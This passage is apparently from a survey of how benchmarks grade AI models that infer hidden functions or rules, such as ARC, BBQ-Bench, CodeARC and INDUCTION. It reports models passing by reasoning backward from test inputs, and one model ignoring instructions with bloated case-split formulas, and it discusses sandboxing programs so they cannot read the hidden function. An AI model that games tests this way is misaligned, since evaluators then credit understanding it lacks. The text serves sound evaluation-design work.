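The newer versions of ARC also grade what a model produces and give no marks for stating a rule. ARC-AGI-2 is passive, like the original, and asks for output grids. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition score on its private test set in 2025 was 24 per cent. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best score by December 2026 was 91.25 per cent, from a system by Yi-Chia Chen.

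Strong systems may well write down rules before answering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several AI agents separately write and test programs that turn the input grids into the output grids. A further step then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed outputs. The grader checks only the final grid, so the score doesn't measure whether any of the programs was right.

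ARC-AGI-3 puts the model into a series of simple interactive games without explaining the rules or the goal, and grades its actions. For each level, it compares the number of actions the model took with the median for people who completed that level. A score of 100 per cent means the model completed every level in no more actions than that median. A model can achieve this without learning the parts of the rules it doesn't need to win.

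The scores depend heavily on what the model can carry over from one move to the next. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and Faisal reports scores of 81.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In a second setup, the provider adapter, which also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, Astra scored 100 per cent and Argon 97.5 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar changes had already tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A low score in the standard setup may therefore mean that the model worked out a rule and then lost track of it.

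ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) describes how the model recorded the games' rules and its plans in its own compact notation. The notes were precise but did not count toward its score. In a separate setup that allowed code, the model built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline could not run code.

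Such tools can raise scores greatly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything they had observed and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent on the public games without this system and 95.35 per cent with it. Some of the gain may come from retries, because the system reran every game that scored below 80, using Sol at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result.

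## What the test inputs give away

A tester who knows the hidden function tends to choose test inputs that suit it, so the inputs are evidence about the function. Backward reasoning from test inputs means using that evidence to infer the function. A model that does this can predict every output correctly even though its own queries never led it to the rule.

### BBQ-Bench

Wu and colleagues found models doing this in BBQ-Bench, the January 2026 benchmark that supplied the threshold function. It has 20 hidden functions, half on numbers and half on strings of letters. One adds up a number's digits, another takes six coordinates and classifies the triangle they form as acute, right or obtuse, and a third moves every letter of a string ten places forward in the alphabet.

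In each round, the model submits a batch of queries, with more for harder functions, and sees the outputs. It then writes its observations, hypotheses and plans on a scratchpad of up to 300 words, and predicts the outputs for a set of test inputs. If every prediction is right, the function counts as solved. Otherwise a new round begins, and the model carries forward only its scratchpad and the record of its queries. It has up to 20 rounds for a string function and 30 for a number function, and it can run Python once in each phase of a round.

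Gemini 3 Pro did best of the ten models, succeeding in 74 of its 80 attempts (92.5 per cent). It found the cubic 6x³ − 9x² + 2x + 3 in four queries, the fewest that can determine a cubic. Models usually failed because they settled on one kind of hypothesis too early. GPT-4.1, for example, was given a cipher that moves the kth letter in alphabetical order forward by k places. It kept submitting strings already in alphabetical order, so it concluded that a letter's position in the string decided how far it moved. When it finally tried an unsorted string, it overlooked the contradiction. More data didn't help. With only the sample pairs that came with the task, GPT-4.1 solved this cipher in 13 of 200 attempts. In ten longer trials without a scratchpad, it succeeded once in 219 rounds, and that was before it had used any query results.

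Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both outscored twelve first-year MIT undergraduates on the same functions. But the students had to write out the rule in plain text, with no test inputs to reason back from, while the models predicted outputs. On the other hand, a person marking a written answer may forgive an imprecise phrase that would have produced a wrong prediction. Because the tests differed, the gap between the scores can't show how much better the models were at finding the rule.

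GPT-5.1 gave the clearest case of backward reasoning, on a function that returns 1 if a string contains "ab". It started with two samples, "jav" → 0 and "pabee" → 1. Both fit a rule about repeated letters, since "pabee" has a double e and "jav" has no repeats. A rule of this kind was still the leading hypothesis on the model's scratchpad when it reached the test. Many of the test inputs contained "ab", and the model then switched to the correct rule without having seen any new outputs.

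Wu and colleagues conclude that the model must have worked backwards from the test inputs. But it might instead have looked at "pabee" again when it had to make predictions, and spotted "ab" without their help. A tester could check by returning the model to the same point, giving it test strings chosen without regard to "ab", and seeing whether it still switches. Wu and colleagues found many other instances in their logs but give no count, so it is unknown how much of the 92.5 per cent depended on such clues.

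### How strong the clue is

Bayes' rule shows how much a list of test inputs can matter. Let h be a hypothesis, D the outputs the model has seen and T the list of test inputs. Then

P(h | D, T) ∝ P(h) × P(D | h) × P(T | h).

P(h) is how plausible the hypothesis was at the start. P(D | h) is 1 if the hypothesis fits every example and 0 otherwise. P(T | h) is the chance that the tester would have picked these inputs if h were the hidden function. When the tester picks inputs without regard to the function, P(T | h) is the same for every hypothesis, so it has no effect.

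Suppose the test consists of ten six-letter strings, and five contain "ab". In a random six-letter string, the pair can start at any of five positions, with a 1 in 676 chance at each, so about 0.74 per cent of such strings contain it. The chance that at least five out of ten random strings contain it is about 5.4 in a billion. But if the rule is "contains ab" and the tester wanted equal numbers of 1s and 0s, we would expect five. The list therefore multiplies the odds of this rule, relative to a rule unrelated to "ab", by nearly 190 million. A model that had put those odds at one in a million should now put them at nearly 190 to 1 in favour.

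Allowing for all 676 pairs the model might have noticed hardly weakens the inference, because the chance that some pair would appear in at least five of ten random strings is still below 4 in a million. The way Wu and colleagues made their test sets matters more. They wrote the strings by hand, and someone inventing pronounceable strings will use "ab" more often than chance. If one in ten such strings contained "ab" anyway, at least five out of ten would contain it about 0.16 per cent of the time. The list would then multiply the odds by only about 600, which would still be enough to overturn a weakly held hypothesis.

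### The best tests leak the most

In the threshold example, a tester who draws inputs at random needs 299 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the wrong rule "x is at least 58". A tester who uses the true function to choose inputs needs only two, 58 and 59. Any threshold below 58 gives 1 at 58, and any threshold above 58 gives 0 at 59, so every wrong threshold fails on one of the two inputs. But a model that sees 58 and 59 as the only test inputs can guess that the output changes between them, answer 0 and 1, and pass without making any queries.

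Inputs far from the threshold can leak as well. To stop a model from doing well by always answering 0, the tester might choose five inputs that give 0 and five that give 1:

7, 19, 33, 41, 55, 63, 70, 78, 86, 94.

A model that has identified the function as a threshold, and assumes that half the answers are 1, will answer 0 for the five smallest numbers and 1 for the five largest. It will get all ten right even though it hasn't identified the threshold's value, which could be anything from 55 to 62.

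### Leaks through feedback

A model can also learn from the tester's response to its predictions. OpenAI's Function Deduction benchmark, from the time of GPT-4, has two modes that differ only in this response. In *Function Deduction*, Betley, Alexandru and colleagues describe 100 hidden functions that each take a whole number from 0 to 100 and return a whole number. For each function, a program picks three test inputs at random and gives them to the model at the start. The model has 20 rounds, and in each round it can either query an input other than those three or guess all three outputs at once. After a wrong guess, the model learns which of the three outputs it got right in the standard mode, but only that at least one was wrong in the hard mode.

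The difference can be large. Suppose a model has narrowed each of the three outputs down to five values but has no rule to choose between them. In the standard mode, it can try a new value for every unsolved output each round, so it will have all three after at most five guesses. In the hard mode, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, so even if it spent all 20 rounds guessing, its chance of success would be only 16 per cent. Each output that the standard mode confirms is also a new example, which may help the model with the others. Both modes discourage guessing to some extent, because a guess uses up a round and a model scores more for finishing early.

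BBQ-Bench gives feedback like the hard mode's. Another round indicates that at least one of the last predictions was wrong, so a model that wrote its hypothesis on the scratchpad has a reason to drop it.

Function Deduction draws its test inputs at random, so they give no clue to the function. But it names them in advance, which lets the model aim its queries at them. For comparison, Betley and colleagues supply a simple program that queries the numbers on either side of each test input and guesses the average, with three ways of rounding. If the function is 3x + 2 and a test input is 40, the program gets 119 and 125, and correctly guesses 122. For x² it would guess 1,601 instead of 1,600. The program succeeds on straight lines without working out the function's underlying logic, although Betley and colleagues write that a model can predict the outputs only by doing so.

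### When looking at the test inputs is fair

Using the test inputs can be legitimate. Someone who has filled in the first two rows of a spreadsheet column wants the remaining rows filled in correctly and may never need a rule for other data, so it is reasonable for a method to look at those rows before answering. Predicting the outputs for particular inputs without first finding a general function is called transduction, while finding a function and then applying it is called induction. In *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025) trace the case for transduction to Vladimir Vapnik, who advised against solving a general problem as a step towards a more specific one.

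Their own method, SYNTRA, combines the two. A language model writes a set of programs, and SYNTRA discards those that don't fit the examples. It runs the rest on the test inputs and treats programs with the same outputs as one hypothesis. It then picks the test input that will eliminate the most hypotheses in the worst case, much as the query 50 does in the threshold example. Nobody is there to supply the true output, so a second language model chooses the most plausible candidate output. SYNTRA eliminates every hypothesis that disagrees with that choice and repeats the process until one is left.

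Lee and colleagues compared this with picking a program at random from those that fitted, and with having GPT-4.1 predict each output directly. The model saw one worked example per task. The table gives each method's task accuracy.

| Method | Playgol (reformatting text) | MBPP+ (short programming tasks) | 1D-ARC (ARC with single rows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random program that fits the example | 66.6% | 70.6% | 24.0% |
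| Direct prediction by GPT-4.1 | 85.7% | 59.7% | 41.9% |
| SYNTRA, with GPT-4.1 choosing outputs | 93.3% | 85.9% | 71.8% |

These figures cover only tasks where the candidates included both a right and a wrong hypothesis, because a method of choosing between them can't help otherwise. MBPP+ also describes each task in words, so it isn't a pure hidden-function test.

In another experiment, on the full sets of tasks, Lee and colleagues added the test inputs to the prompt of the model that writes the programs. They tried this with two ways of generating programs. On Playgol, the share of tasks solved rose from 72.7 to 80.4 per cent with one and from 76.9 to 83.2 per cent with the other. On MBPP+, where each task had 50 test inputs, the scores fell from 64.8 to 63.5 per cent and from 56.9 to 49.3 per cent, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the length of the prompt. The Playgol gains suggest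 that test inputs can help even when they weren't chosen to expose the rule, because they show what kinds of input the function has to handle. In a hidden-function test, the tester can give this information openly by describing the allowed inputs before the model starts exploring.

*ARC Prize 2025* explains that ARC permits transduction by design, since each problem comes with its test inputs. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared induction and transduction on the original ARC. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on artificial ARC-style problems. The inductive version wrote up to 20,000 Python programs for each problem, kept those that reproduced the examples and took a majority vote of their test outputs. The transductive version produced the output grid directly.

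On 400 public problems, induction solved 38 per cent and transduction solved 29 per cent. Transduction reached 43 per cent when Li and colleagues trained the model further on each problem's examples and compared its answers across altered versions of the problem. They then combined the two methods, using transduction only when no program fitted the examples. The combination solved 56.75 per cent, close to the average person's 60.2 per cent.

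The combination helped because the two approaches solved different problems. In an earlier experiment with less training data, each approach failed on most of the problems the other solved, and this was still true when Li and colleagues retrained the models from different random starting points. Programs were better at counting, for instance, and direct prediction was better at judging whether a shape was more horizontal or more vertical. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that all of that year's top entries combined the two approaches, while the best single-approach entries scored around 40 per cent.

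Scores have since risen far above these. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports over 96 per cent on the original ARC for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The approaches have also become harder to tell apart. Some of the 2025 competition entries gradually improved programs written in Python or plain language. Others adjusted a network's parameters on a single problem's examples, and *ARC Prize 2025* describes this as another way of searching for a program.

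BBQ-Bench set out to measure whether a model can work out a function from its own experiments. Direct prediction is a poor way to show this, though it is a fair way to solve an ARC problem, where the task is to produce a particular grid.

### Ways to stop the leak

**Drawing tests without regard to the function.** If the tester draws inputs by a method that doesn't depend on the hidden function, P(T | h) is the same for every hypothesis. But the tests are weaker. Ten random six-letter strings will include no "ab" at all about 93 per cent of the time, so a model that always answers 0 will usually pass. The tester would need 405 strings for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that contains "ab". A different way of drawing inputs sometimes solves this. About half of all random strings of 470 letters contain "ab", and about half contain any other given pair of different letters, so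 such strings test the rule well without revealing it. They are tedious to read, but a model that can run code can use it to check them.

The tester can add decoys, which are inputs that hint at other rules. For the threshold function, the test might consist of 18, 19, 34, 35, 58, 59, 77 and 78. A model can then narrow the threshold to 18, 34, 58 or 77, but it can't tell which. The list still gives away a lot, because a model that sees it while it can still make queries needs only two queries to find the threshold instead of seven.

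Decoys also have to fit what the model already knows. In the "ab" task, strings containing "th" or "qu" would be poor decoys, because neither pair occurs in "pabee". Strings containing "pa", "be" or "ee" would be better, and they would also expose a model that had wrongly taken one of those pairs to be the rule. The hard part is thinking of the rival rules, and in an interactive task the tester can't finish doing this until the model has made all its queries.

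Showing each test input in a separate session keeps the model from noticing that half of them share a feature. However, the tester then has to repeat the whole record of queries in every session, which multiplies the cost of running the model by the number of tests. The model may also settle on a different hypothesis each time, in which case its score doesn't measure the accuracy of any single one. Even a single input can help the model guess the rule. Suppose a model has worked out that the rule depends on one of the pairs in "pabee", which are "pa", "ab", "be" and "ee". If the test input is "cabins", the model can guess that the pair is "ab", because it is the only one of the four that appears in the input.

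To prevent trial and error, the tester can withhold test results from the model. One way is to test it only once, at the end, but this gives no record of when the model found the rule. Another is to test it after every round and let it continue to the end of its budget even if it has already succeeded. This uses more queries, and the model must not carry the test inputs into the next round. With either option, the inputs themselves still contain clues.

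Wu and colleagues suggest that a future version of BBQ-Bench could have models submit their guess as code or as a written explanation. This prevents the test inputs from giving away information about the function only if the model submits its guess before seeing them. Asking for code doesn't ensure this, since the program-writing model of Li and colleagues had the test input in its prompt. Even after submitting a rule, a model that makes its own predictions can abandon the rule when it sees the test, as GPT-5.1 did with its repeated-letters rule. The tester can detect this by comparing the predictions with the rule, or prevent it by having a computer or another person apply the rule.

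If something other than the model applies the model's stated rule, the model never needs to see the test inputs. The tester can then use 58 and 59 without revealing anything, and can reuse them in later rounds, although the model still learns from each reported failure that its last rule was wrong. This method penalizes a model that can predict the outputs but can't write the function down, which is why Yin and colleagues decided against using code throughout ORACLE.

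## Grading a hypothesis written as code or a formula

When a model states its hypothesis as a program, the grader can run that program and the hidden function f on the same inputs and compare the outputs. For the threshold function on the numbers 0 to 99, this takes 100 comparisons, and a program that matches f on all of them is correct. Most functions have far too many inputs to test them all, so the grader must rely on weaker evidence.

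### Running the program

A submitted program may loop forever or delete files. If the grader keeps the hidden function f where the program can reach it, the program can call f and return f's outputs. Graders therefore run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that gives it only its input, and stop any run that exceeds a time limit.

Graders also need a rule for runs that fail. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) treat a crash or a time-out as an output like any other, so a program is wrong if it returns a value where the hidden function crashes. Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) give an example in *CodeARC*, a benchmark of hidden Python functions. The hidden function checked whether a list's elements were all different by putting them in a set, so it crashed on elements that Python can't put in a set, such as other lists. The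 model's first program compared the elements in pairs and returned an answer. The grader rejected it, and the model switched to using a set so that its program would crash too. Many programmers would prefer the first version. A tester who doesn't want to grade accidents like this has to declare the allowed inputs and test only those.

Comparing two outputs takes care, because Python treats True and 1 as equal, but not the list [1, 2] and the tuple (1, 2). A plain == check will accept a program that returns 1 instead of True, and reject one that returns the right numbers in the wrong kind of container.

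### Why no procedure decides equivalence

No procedure can correctly tell a grader, for every pair of programs, whether the two are behaviourally equivalent. For any program P that needs no input, one can write a program g that takes a number n, runs P for n steps, and returns 1 if P has stopped and 0 if it hasn't. This g is equivalent to the program "always return 0" exactly when P never stops. A procedure that could always test equivalence would therefore reveal whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. Accepting only programs that always finish wouldn't help, because g always finishes.

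The proof rules out a method that works for every pair of programs. Many pairs are easy to check, but a pair can be hard even when both programs are short. For example, suppose one program takes four whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3 and the others at least 1, and returns 1 if aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and 0 otherwise. The other program always returns 0. The two are equivalent, but showing this means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians about 350 years.

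A grader can prove a hypothesis wrong by finding one input on which its output differs from the hidden function's. But if the inputs are unlimited and the grader knows nothing about the two programs beyond their outputs, no number of matching outputs can prove the hypothesis right.

### What graders do instead

If there are few enough possible inputs, the grader can try them all. A computer can quickly get through the 111,111 lists of up to five digits, but not the 10²⁰ lists of ten numbers from 0 to 99.

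The grader can also restrict the language in which the model answers. If f and the hypothesis are both polynomials of degree three or less, four inputs are enough to compare them, because two such polynomials that agree at four points are identical. For formulas built from comparisons, simple arithmetic and logical connectives, the grader can use a solver such as Z3, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions or proves that none exist. To compare "x > 58" with "x ≥ 59", the grader asks the solver for an x that makes exactly one of them true. The solver returns a value such as 58.5 or, if x must be a whole number, proves that none exists.

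For programs in a general language like Python, the usual substitute for an exact check is random testing. It takes 2,995 random tests to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a program that is wrong on 0.1 per cent of inputs. A computer can often run that many in seconds, whereas a model would have to make 2,995 predictions and would probably make mistakes on some of them.

That figure assumes that the solver settled on the program before anyone drew the tests. If the solver uses the same tests to choose among many candidates, a wrong one may get through by luck. Chan and Cotterell give a bound that allows for this. Let p be the probability that a language model gave the program before making any queries, and let N be the number of random inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program that agrees with f on all N inputs has an error rate of at most

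(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / N.

With 64 inputs, δ = 0.05 and p = 1/1,000, the bound is about 15 per cent. For a single program chosen in advance, 64 passes would rule out error rates above about 4.6 per cent with the same confidence. Lowering the selected program's bound to 1 per cent takes about 990 inputs.

Random tests are poor at finding rare exceptions. Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 999,999 and the model submits "greater than 58, except that 83 gives 0". Ten thousand random tests have a 1 per cent chance of including 83, but someone reading the program would see 83 and try it. Differential testing uses this kind of information to search for an input on which the submitted program and f disagree. Wei and colleagues use two existing tools for this. Pynguin generates tests for Python code automatically, and Mokav has a language model propose inputs and checks them by running the programs.

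A pass from such a tool means only that it found no difference, so the score depends on how well it searched. For this reason, Chan and Cotterell ran Mokav with the same language model, Qwen2.5-32B, for every model whose programs it graded. A thorough search can also be too strict for some purposes, since it may reject a program over an input that almost never occurs in use.

### Wrong programs that pass

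Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how many wrong programs pass weak tests. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with fewer than ten tests each on average. Their system, EvalPlus, produced about 80 times as many tests by having a language model write new inputs, automatically altering those to make many more, and taking the correct outputs from a reference solution. With the added tests, GPT-4's success rate fell from 88.4 to 76.2 per cent, so about one in seven of the programs that had passed the original tests was wrong. Weak tests are likely to let through at least as many wrong programs when a solver has only examples, instead of the written descriptions HumanEval provides, because there are more ways to be nearly right.

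Wei and colleagues built CodeARC from 1,114 Python functions in three public collections of programming problems, with the descriptions removed. The model starts with ten input–output examples and can query more inputs until it has seen 30 pairs. It can submit a program up to twice to a differential tester, which looks for inputs on which the program and the hidden function give different outputs. If the first submission fails, the tester returns one such input with both outputs. The model solves the problem if its final program passes.

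Each function appeared once under a neutral name, "solution", and once under a descriptive name such as "is_palindrome". These are some of the success rates from 2025:

| Model | Neutral name | Descriptive name |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 52.7% | 59.5% |
| o1-mini | 47.7% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% | 49.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.8% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 37.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.7% | 19.3% |

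The neutral column is the better measure of inference from examples, since a name like "is_palindrome" reveals most of what the function does. Even with a neutral name, a model's answer may come from a similar problem in its training data.

Wei and colleagues also looked at the first program that o3-mini wrote for each problem, counting both versions of every function. Of these 2,228 programs, 1,506 (67.6 per cent) reproduced the ten starting examples, but only 866 (38.9 per cent) passed the differential tester. So 640 of the programs that fitted every starting example (42 per cent) were still wrong. The other 722 programs failed on at least one starting example, an error that running the program would have exposed.

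They conclude that ten examples often underspecify the function. Any ten examples would do so if every Python program counts as a candidate. The more informative finding is that o3-mini's preferred guess among the programs that fit was often not the tester's function.

The final scores also include help from the grader, which gave a counterexample when a submission failed. Averaged over the two versions, o3-mini's success rate was 56.1 per cent, compared with 38.9 per cent for its first programs. It gained those 17 points after a failed submission, when it could use the counterexample and any queries it had left. The model's choice of queries seems to have mattered less, since it still solved 51.3 per cent with a limit of 10 pairs, which left no room for queries beyond the starting examples.

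Chan and Cotterell removed the second submission and let an algorithm choose the queries. A language model writes 64 candidate programs, and the algorithm discards those that don't fit the examples. It groups programs that give the same outputs on 64 sample inputs into one hypothesis, and weights each hypothesis by the probability the language model assigns to its programs. It then queries the input whose output should most reduce the uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, much as a solver of the threshold problem starts with 50. When one hypothesis has more than half the weight, the algorithm submits a program from that group.

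With ten starting examples and neutral names, this raised Qwen2.5-32B's success rate from 29.9 per cent under CodeARC's original procedure to 41.5 per cent. Olmo3-7B improved most, from 11.3 to 33.2 per cent, while Ministral-8B did worse. With only one starting example, the algorithm confidently chose a wrong program in 34 to 63 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Chan and Cotterell attribute this to the language models, which assigned far too much probability to their top guesses.

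When the algorithm compared programs on only a few inputs, Mokav often rejected a program that had agreed with f on all of those inputs. Agreement became a more reliable sign of correctness as the sample grew towards 256 inputs.

All six of their models were small and open, and o3-mini dates from early 2025. The 52.7 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how well the leading models of late 2026 could do on CodeARC.

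### Fitting the examples with a table

A grader without access to f can still check a program against the examples. In their survey, Chen and colleagues propose a score for this called observation coverage. The grader turns the stated rule into something it can apply, usually code, and tests it on each observed example. The score is the proportion of examples the rule passes, so a rule that accounts for three out of five scores 0.6.

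In the survey's list problem, the function swaps the first and last elements. The rule "reverse the list" gets [5, 9] → [9, 5] and [3, 3, 4] → [4, 3, 3] right but fails on the two longer lists, so its coverage is 0.5. All-or-nothing grading would give it zero. Chen and colleagues intend coverage as feedback for a model still revising its rule, and it suits that purpose because it distinguishes a rule that fits half the examples from one that fits none. It is too generous as a final grade, since the 640 wrong programs in CodeARC all had a coverage of 1 on the starting examples.

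A lookup table also has full coverage. After the seven threshold queries, a model could submit a program that stores the seven outputs and returns 0 for everything else. That program returns 1 only for 59, 62 and 75, so it is wrong on 38 of the 100 inputs and has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing ten random tests. Testing on held-out inputs therefore detects pure lookup tables well enough.

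A wrong rule with added exceptions is harder to detect. "Greater than 50, except for 56, 57 and 58" also fits all seven queries. It is wrong only on 51 to 55, and it passes ten random tests 60 per cent of the time. But it needs four numbers where the true rule needs one, so a grader might penalise length, just as each exception adds to the length of a two-part code.

### Formula bloat in INDUCTION

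*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) measures how often models rely on such patches. The benchmark's main version has 375 problems, each with four to ten small "worlds" of 5 to 12 objects. Objects can have the properties P and Q and can be linked by the relations R and S. The tester labels some objects in each world using a planted formula, and the model must write a single logical formula that picks out exactly the labelled objects in every world. Because the worlds are finite, a computer can check the model's formula on every object.

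In one problem, the planted formula gives an object the label if everything it has an S-link to has an R-link to something with property Q. The formula's parse tree has 15 nodes, roughly one per symbol. GPT-5.2 submitted a correct answer with 370 nodes. It sorted the worlds into types, for instance by whether some object had no outgoing R-link, and applied a different rule to each type, although the prompt had asked for simple formulas without case-splitting.

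The benchmark therefore reports a second score, which counts a formula only if it has at most 25 more nodes than the planted one. Batzoglou also generated five new worlds for each problem and checked how often formulas that fitted the original worlds were right about every object in a new one. In the table, a formula is "compact" if it has at most one more node than the planted formula, and "longer" otherwise.

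| Model | Fits all worlds | Fits, within 25 nodes | Compact formulas: new worlds right | Longer formulas: new worlds right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 50.7% | 46.7% | 97.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.7% | 19.5% | 88.7% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.1% | 17.6% | 84.8% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.6% | 17.6% | 83.6% | 53.3% |

Grok 4 returned no answer for about a third of the problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 returned none for about a quarter. Missing answers count as wrong in the first two columns.

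There is good evidence that length is a warning sign in itself, and not just because models resort to long formulas on hard problems. Batzoglou compared different models' answers to the same problem, leaving out any that matched the planted formula exactly. On the 42 problems with both a compact and a longer answer, the compact ones were right in 86 per cent of new worlds and the longer ones in 10 per cent.

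A formula's length doesn't show whether its rule is right. In one problem, the planted formula had size 20 and required an R-link to an object with particular properties. Three models found formulas of size 12 or 13 that required only an S-link to any object. These formulas fitted every world the models had seen but expressed a different rule. A grader who rewarded the shortest fitting formula would have preferred them to the planted one.

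The benchmark's contrastive version shows that a length limit can do little when the examples fit many rules. In this version, a formula must match the labels in about eight worlds and get at least one label wrong in each of two or three others. GPT-5.2 met this condition on 82.5 per cent of problems, but its compact formulas matched only 5.1 per cent of new worlds of the first kind, and no model's compact formulas did better than 12.9 per cent. The tester had deliberately let some simple rival rules fit the first group of worlds so that the second group could eliminate them. Many formulas other than the planted rule still satisfied both conditions.

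### Minimal rules in InductionBench

A tester can avoid that problem by choosing functions that the examples are guaranteed to identify. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses functions that rewrite strings one letter at a time, where each change depends on a few neighbouring letters. A rule might be "an a that follows a b becomes b". Given the type of function and the number of letters that matter, a known set of short examples is enough to determine the function, and a known algorithm can recover it.

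Each function also has a unique smallest set of rules, so the grader can compare the model's rules directly with the correct ones. Recall is the share of the correct rules that the model found, and precision is the share of the model's rules that are correct. Compatibility is 1 if the model's rules together reproduce every example and 0 otherwise. If the rule above is the whole function and the model adds "an a that follows bb becomes b", its recall and compatibility are both 1, but its precision is 1/2 because the extra rule is redundant. A model that turned every example into a separate rule would have a compatibility of 1 and very low precision.

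The hardest setting that Hua and colleagues tested on all six of their models used four letters, three rules and a window of four letters. For functions that depend on the preceding input letters, o3-mini found most of the rules, with a recall of 73 per cent and a precision of 60 per cent. But its compatibility was only 10 per cent, meaning that its complete set of rules reproduced the examples for one function in ten. The other models, including GPT-4o and o1-mini, had a compatibility of zero. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

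Matching rules against a minimal set gives partial credit, but it depends on the exact form of the answer. If the model splits a correct rule into several cases, those cases would earn nothing, even if together they were equivalent to the rule. Equivalence is also easy to misjudge by eye. Hua and colleagues illustrate redundancy by replacing "an a that follows b becomes b" with two rules, one for an a that follows "ab" and one for an a that follows "bb". These aren't quite equivalent. The original rule turns the string "ba" into "bb", but neither replacement applies, because only one letter comes before the a. Running both versions on all strings of up to three letters would have revealed the difference.

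### Close numbers and the right expression

The grader can check whether a numerical formula gives values close to those of f, or whether it is the same expression as f. A formula can pass either check and fail the other.

Computers round decimals, so the grader can't demand exact equality and has to choose a tolerance. A common choice is to accept g(x) if

|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ τ |f(x)|,

where τ might be 0.01, for an error of up to 1 per cent. Suppose f(x) = sin x and the tester draws inputs between 0 and 0.2. The formula g(x) = x is within 0.7 per cent everywhere in that range, so it passes. At x = 3 it is about 21 times too large. A tighter tolerance would catch it, and so would a wider range of inputs.

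The opposite grading error occurs when a model finds the right kind of expression but gets a constant slightly wrong. If f(x) = eˣ and the model submits e^(1.01x), the two differ by about 1 per cent at x = 1 and by a factor of 2.7 at x = 100. A numerical test with large inputs will score this as a complete failure, although the model has identified exponential growth.

A grader that checks the expression itself has to recognise equivalent forms. Chen and colleagues give the example of the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, for which both (−1)ⁿ and cos(nπ) are correct. The two agree for every whole number n but not in between. At n = ½, the cosine is 0, while (−1)ⁿ isn't a real number. Algebra software can often simplify one expression into another, but Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no procedure can always decide whether two formulas are equal everywhere if they may combine polynomials,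 exponentials, sines and absolute values.

Two benchmarks from 2025 score an equation's numerical fit separately from whether its expression is right. One of them, *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues), has 239 problems from four scientific fields in which the model must find an equation. Some use familiar physics equations in an unfamiliar arrangement and others include invented terms, so recalling textbook equations isn't enough. The best system tested found the right expression for 31.5 per cent of the problems, a measure called symbolic accuracy.

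*NewtonBench*, by Zheng, Tam and colleagues, has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, in which models run simulated experiments to discover altered versions of known laws. The models' success fell sharply as the simulated systems became more complex, and even small amounts of measurement noise lowered it a lot. Noise also makes a close numerical fit weaker evidence for an expression, because more expressions fit the data to within the noise.

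If the tester gives away the form of the equation, only its constants are left to grade. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, did this with a formula from economics for how much a person values a basket of goods:

U = (a₁x₁ʳ + a₂x₂ʳ + …)^(1/r).

Here x₁, x₂, … are the quantities of each good, and the model has to find the weights a₁, a₂, … and the exponent r. Each query consists of two baskets, and the answer is the one with the higher U. The score is 1 minus the root-mean-square error, a kind of average error, between the model's constants and the true ones.

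Comparing a model's stated weights with the true ones measures something different from prediction. If one basket contains more of every good, any positive weights will rank it higher, so a model with badly wrong weights can still predict many comparisons correctly. Doubling all the weights never changes which basket ranks higher, so comparing weights is fair only if the tester fixes their total, for example at 1.

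### What code answers add and what they confound

A code answer prevents mistakes in applying the rule and keeps the test inputs hidden from the model. It also gives the grader a program to keep. If someone later suspects that a wrong rule passed, they can run the program on better inputs, whereas a list of predictions covers only the inputs chosen for the original test.

The drawback is that the score now depends on programming as well as inference. A bug in one line can make a correct idea fail every test. Geng and colleagues found that writing code can also interfere with the inference itself. They had GPT-4o query hidden list-processing programs and, in some conditions, write down its current hypothesis after every five queries. It scored 43.4 without writing hypotheses, 47.6 when it wrote them in words and 19.2 when it wrote them as Python programs. For the economics formula, words and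 Python did about equally well, at 38.8 and 39.9. Zheng and colleagues report a related effect in NewtonBench, where letting the stronger models run code could lower their scores because they stopped exploring too early and settled for a good-enough formula.

GPT-4o is an old model, and a model that is better at programming might do no worse when it has to write its hypothesis in Python. A tester can check this by giving the model the rule in words and asking for a program. If the model can turn "swap the first and last elements" into code, poor programming probably isn't why it failed to find the rule. If it can't, the tester should also grade its predictions or ask for the rule in words.

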